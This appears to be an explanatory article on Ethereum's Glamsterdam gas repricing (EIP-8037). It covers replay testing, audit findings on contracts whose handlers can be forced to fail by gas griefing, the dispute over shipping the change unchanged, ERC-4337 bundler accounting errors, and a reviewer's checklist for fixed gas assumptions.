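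On 24 August the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reported on a large test in which the Foundation's researchers replayed past transactions from the main network under the new prices. The large majority behaved exactly as before. Others succeeded with differences such as higher gas use, some ran out of gas but succeeded with a higher limit, and the rest failed even with a much higher limit. The Foundation published a page where developers can look up a contract by its address, and began contacting the teams most affected.

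Replaying past transactions is a good way to find valid calls that will break, but a poor way to find handlers that attackers can newly trigger. Under the old rules, an attempt to leave the inner call short of gas failed and cost the attacker a fee, so the history will contain few such attempts. The replay also reuses each sender's original gas limit or a higher one, whereas an attacker would choose a harmful combination of call and gas limit.

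ChainSecurity published its analysis of this side of the problem on 13 October. BTC-ECHO noted that the firm had by then demonstrated the mechanism but not an attack on a particular protocol. On 22 October, the Ethereum Foundation announced that the Hoodi test, due four days later, was postponed.

On 6 November Marius van der Wijden wrote on the Ethereum Foundation's *Research & Development* page that ChainSecurity had found a few projects that would be vulnerable after the upgrade. iProUP's *Ethereum frena pruebas de Glamsterdam por riesgos en contratos inteligentes ya desplegados* reported that ChainSecurity and a second firm, Dedaub, were to deliver audits by 13 November, and that the Foundation wanted no final decision before the audits were public. The Foundation was meanwhile preparing possible changes to the specification.

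At the meeting of 26 November, the teams that write Ethereum's execution software reached what The Block called a rough consensus to keep EIP-8037 as it was. Van der Wijden had written in early November that the Hoodi upgrade would wait until the issues were resolved, but the contracts' owners were left to resolve them. According to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum’s Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*, they have until 15 December for critical problems and until 10 January for the rest, and the upgrade is expected on the main network in late January or early February.

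The first deadline is the day the Hoodi test begins, so teams will have to find their critical problems elsewhere, such as on Sepolia or the Platåberget test network.

### Was it right to ship it unchanged?

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Van der Wijden puts the number of contracts that could be affected at around 15,000, and auditors and Foundation researchers have identified about 200 potential trouble spots, according to CryptoPotato. iProUP mentions a developer's warning of up to 200,000 contracts, which the Foundation has not confirmed. The figures measure different things, because a contract may depend on an assumption about gas without giving anyone a way to profit from breaking it, and many contracts are copies of the same code.

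The main argument for going ahead is that Ethereum needs the new prices before it can raise the block limit further. In the forum discussion, one supporter called the proposal a blocker. A developer from OpenZeppelin, which maintains a widely used library of contract code, also supported the change, although he expected it to affect some contracts badly. He argued that an underpriced operation threatens every application on the network, and that gas prices had not been constant for years, which contracts and compilers took into account. He also pointed out that using more gas need not mean higher fees, because a larger block limit may make each unit cheaper.

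The counterargument is that nobody can change some of these contracts. Immutability is a selling point on Ethereum, and people who put money into an immutable contract did so under rules that made it safe. Even if fixed gas checks were always a bad idea, the users who bear the loss didn't write them.

Some projects object to the prices themselves. Teams that build confidential tokens, which hide balances and amounts, wrote in the forum that every transfer between existing holders creates at least seven new slots. The state gas for one transfer would rise from about 140,000 to 685,440. They asked for a delay until the next upgrade or a smaller first increase, and said the schedule left them too little time to redesign.

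The decision seems defensible for the calls that break, since they fail visibly and a higher gas limit fixes most of them. It is harder to defend for handlers that become exploitable, because the first visible sign may be an attack. A delay would have given the auditors more time to look for these handlers, but it would not have helped contracts that no one can update, unless the developers had also changed the specification.

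### Splitting the bill between accounts

ERC-4337 is a standard that lets contracts serve as user accounts. Users sign operations, and a service called a bundler puts many of them into one transaction. A shared contract, the EntryPoint, runs the operations and charges each account for its gas to reimburse the bundler. The EntryPoint calculates how much gas an operation used by reading the remaining gas before and after it runs and subtracting.

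Dwellir, a company that runs blockchain nodes, points out that after Glamsterdam these readings no longer include state gas from the reserve. An operation that writes two new slots uses 24,200 gas for execution and 195,840 for state. With a full reserve, the two readings differ by only about 24,200, so the account pays for roughly a ninth of what the bundler owes for those writes. One operation can also use up the reserve that the bundler meant for another. The second operation must then take its state gas from the normal budget and may run out of gas.

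Bundlers therefore need to account for state gas separately from `gasleft()`. They can avoid most of the problem by keeping each transaction's gas limit at or below 16,777,216. The reserve then starts empty, so state charges come out of the normal budget and `gasleft()` reflects them. However, fewer operations that create state then fit into a bundle.

This mistake can happen without an attacker. The subtraction was correct while gas was a single number, and an evaluator that reads one meter before and after a run will have the same error if somebody later adds a second meter.

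### What to look for in a review

Fixed gas amounts are the easiest to find, because a text search turns up most of them. Solidity's `transfer` and `send` give the recipient 2,300 gas. A recipient can read one stored value within that limit today, with 200 gas to spare, but could not if the first read rose to 3,000 gas, as in the preliminary figures. Ethernal, which makes tools for exploring blockchains, gives the example of contracts that deploy others with a fixed limit of about 100,000 gas. That will be too little, because creating a contract will use 183,600 gas before any of its code is stored. Transactions signed in advance also have fixed gas amounts, because the signature covers the gas limit and nobody but the signer can raise it.

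The defence against griefing can itself contain a fixed gas amount that is easy to miss. Suppose a relayer's contract requires 300,000 gas for a request that writes two new slots. After the upgrade, the request will need about 475,800 if the reserve is empty, so anyone can supply enough gas to pass the check but too little for the call to finish. It is safer for the user's wallet to estimate the amount and the user to sign it than to fix it in the contract's code.

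Wherever the code branches on `gasleft()`, the reviewer should ask what happens if a hostile caller chooses which branch runs. Stopping a payout early is harmless if the next call resumes where it stopped, but skipping a price update or a permission check is not. A branch that reverts when gas is low is usually safe in itself, but a contract higher in the call chain may catch the failure and act on it, as in the example with the 20,000-gas check.

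A `catch` block usually can't determine why the call failed. The interpreter `run` had separate outcomes for this, but an Ethereum contract receives only a failure flag and any data the inner contract returned. Running out of gas returns no data, and neither does a bare `revert()`. The handler can therefore act only on specific error messages it expects and undo the transaction in all other cases. Even this can go wrong if a further call made by the inner contract runs out of gas and the inner contract then reports an ordinary error. Checking the gas before the call is more reliable, and careful developers do both.

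The harm a forced failure does depends on whether and how the operation can be retried. For example, a bridge is a contract that delivers messages from another blockchain, and its handler might save failed messages in new storage slots. If anyone can retry a saved message with more gas, an attacker can only delay it. If the handler instead cancels the message permanently, the attacker can decide which messages arrive. A retry with the same fixed gas amount as the first attempt will fail again.

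Reading the code works best alongside a test that runs each function at many gas limits, from far too little to plenty. Every run should end either with the full result or with nothing changed. Any other outcome shows that the gas limit affects more than whether the function completes, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. For contracts that will still be in use after Glamsterdam, the test has to cover the new prices with both an empty and a full reserve.

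The steps between limits must be small. In the forum's example, the handler succeeds under the new rules only if the outer contract has between roughly 12,100 and 20,300 gas left when it makes the call. A test that raises the limit by 50,000 each time would probably skip that range, but an attacker can aim for it.
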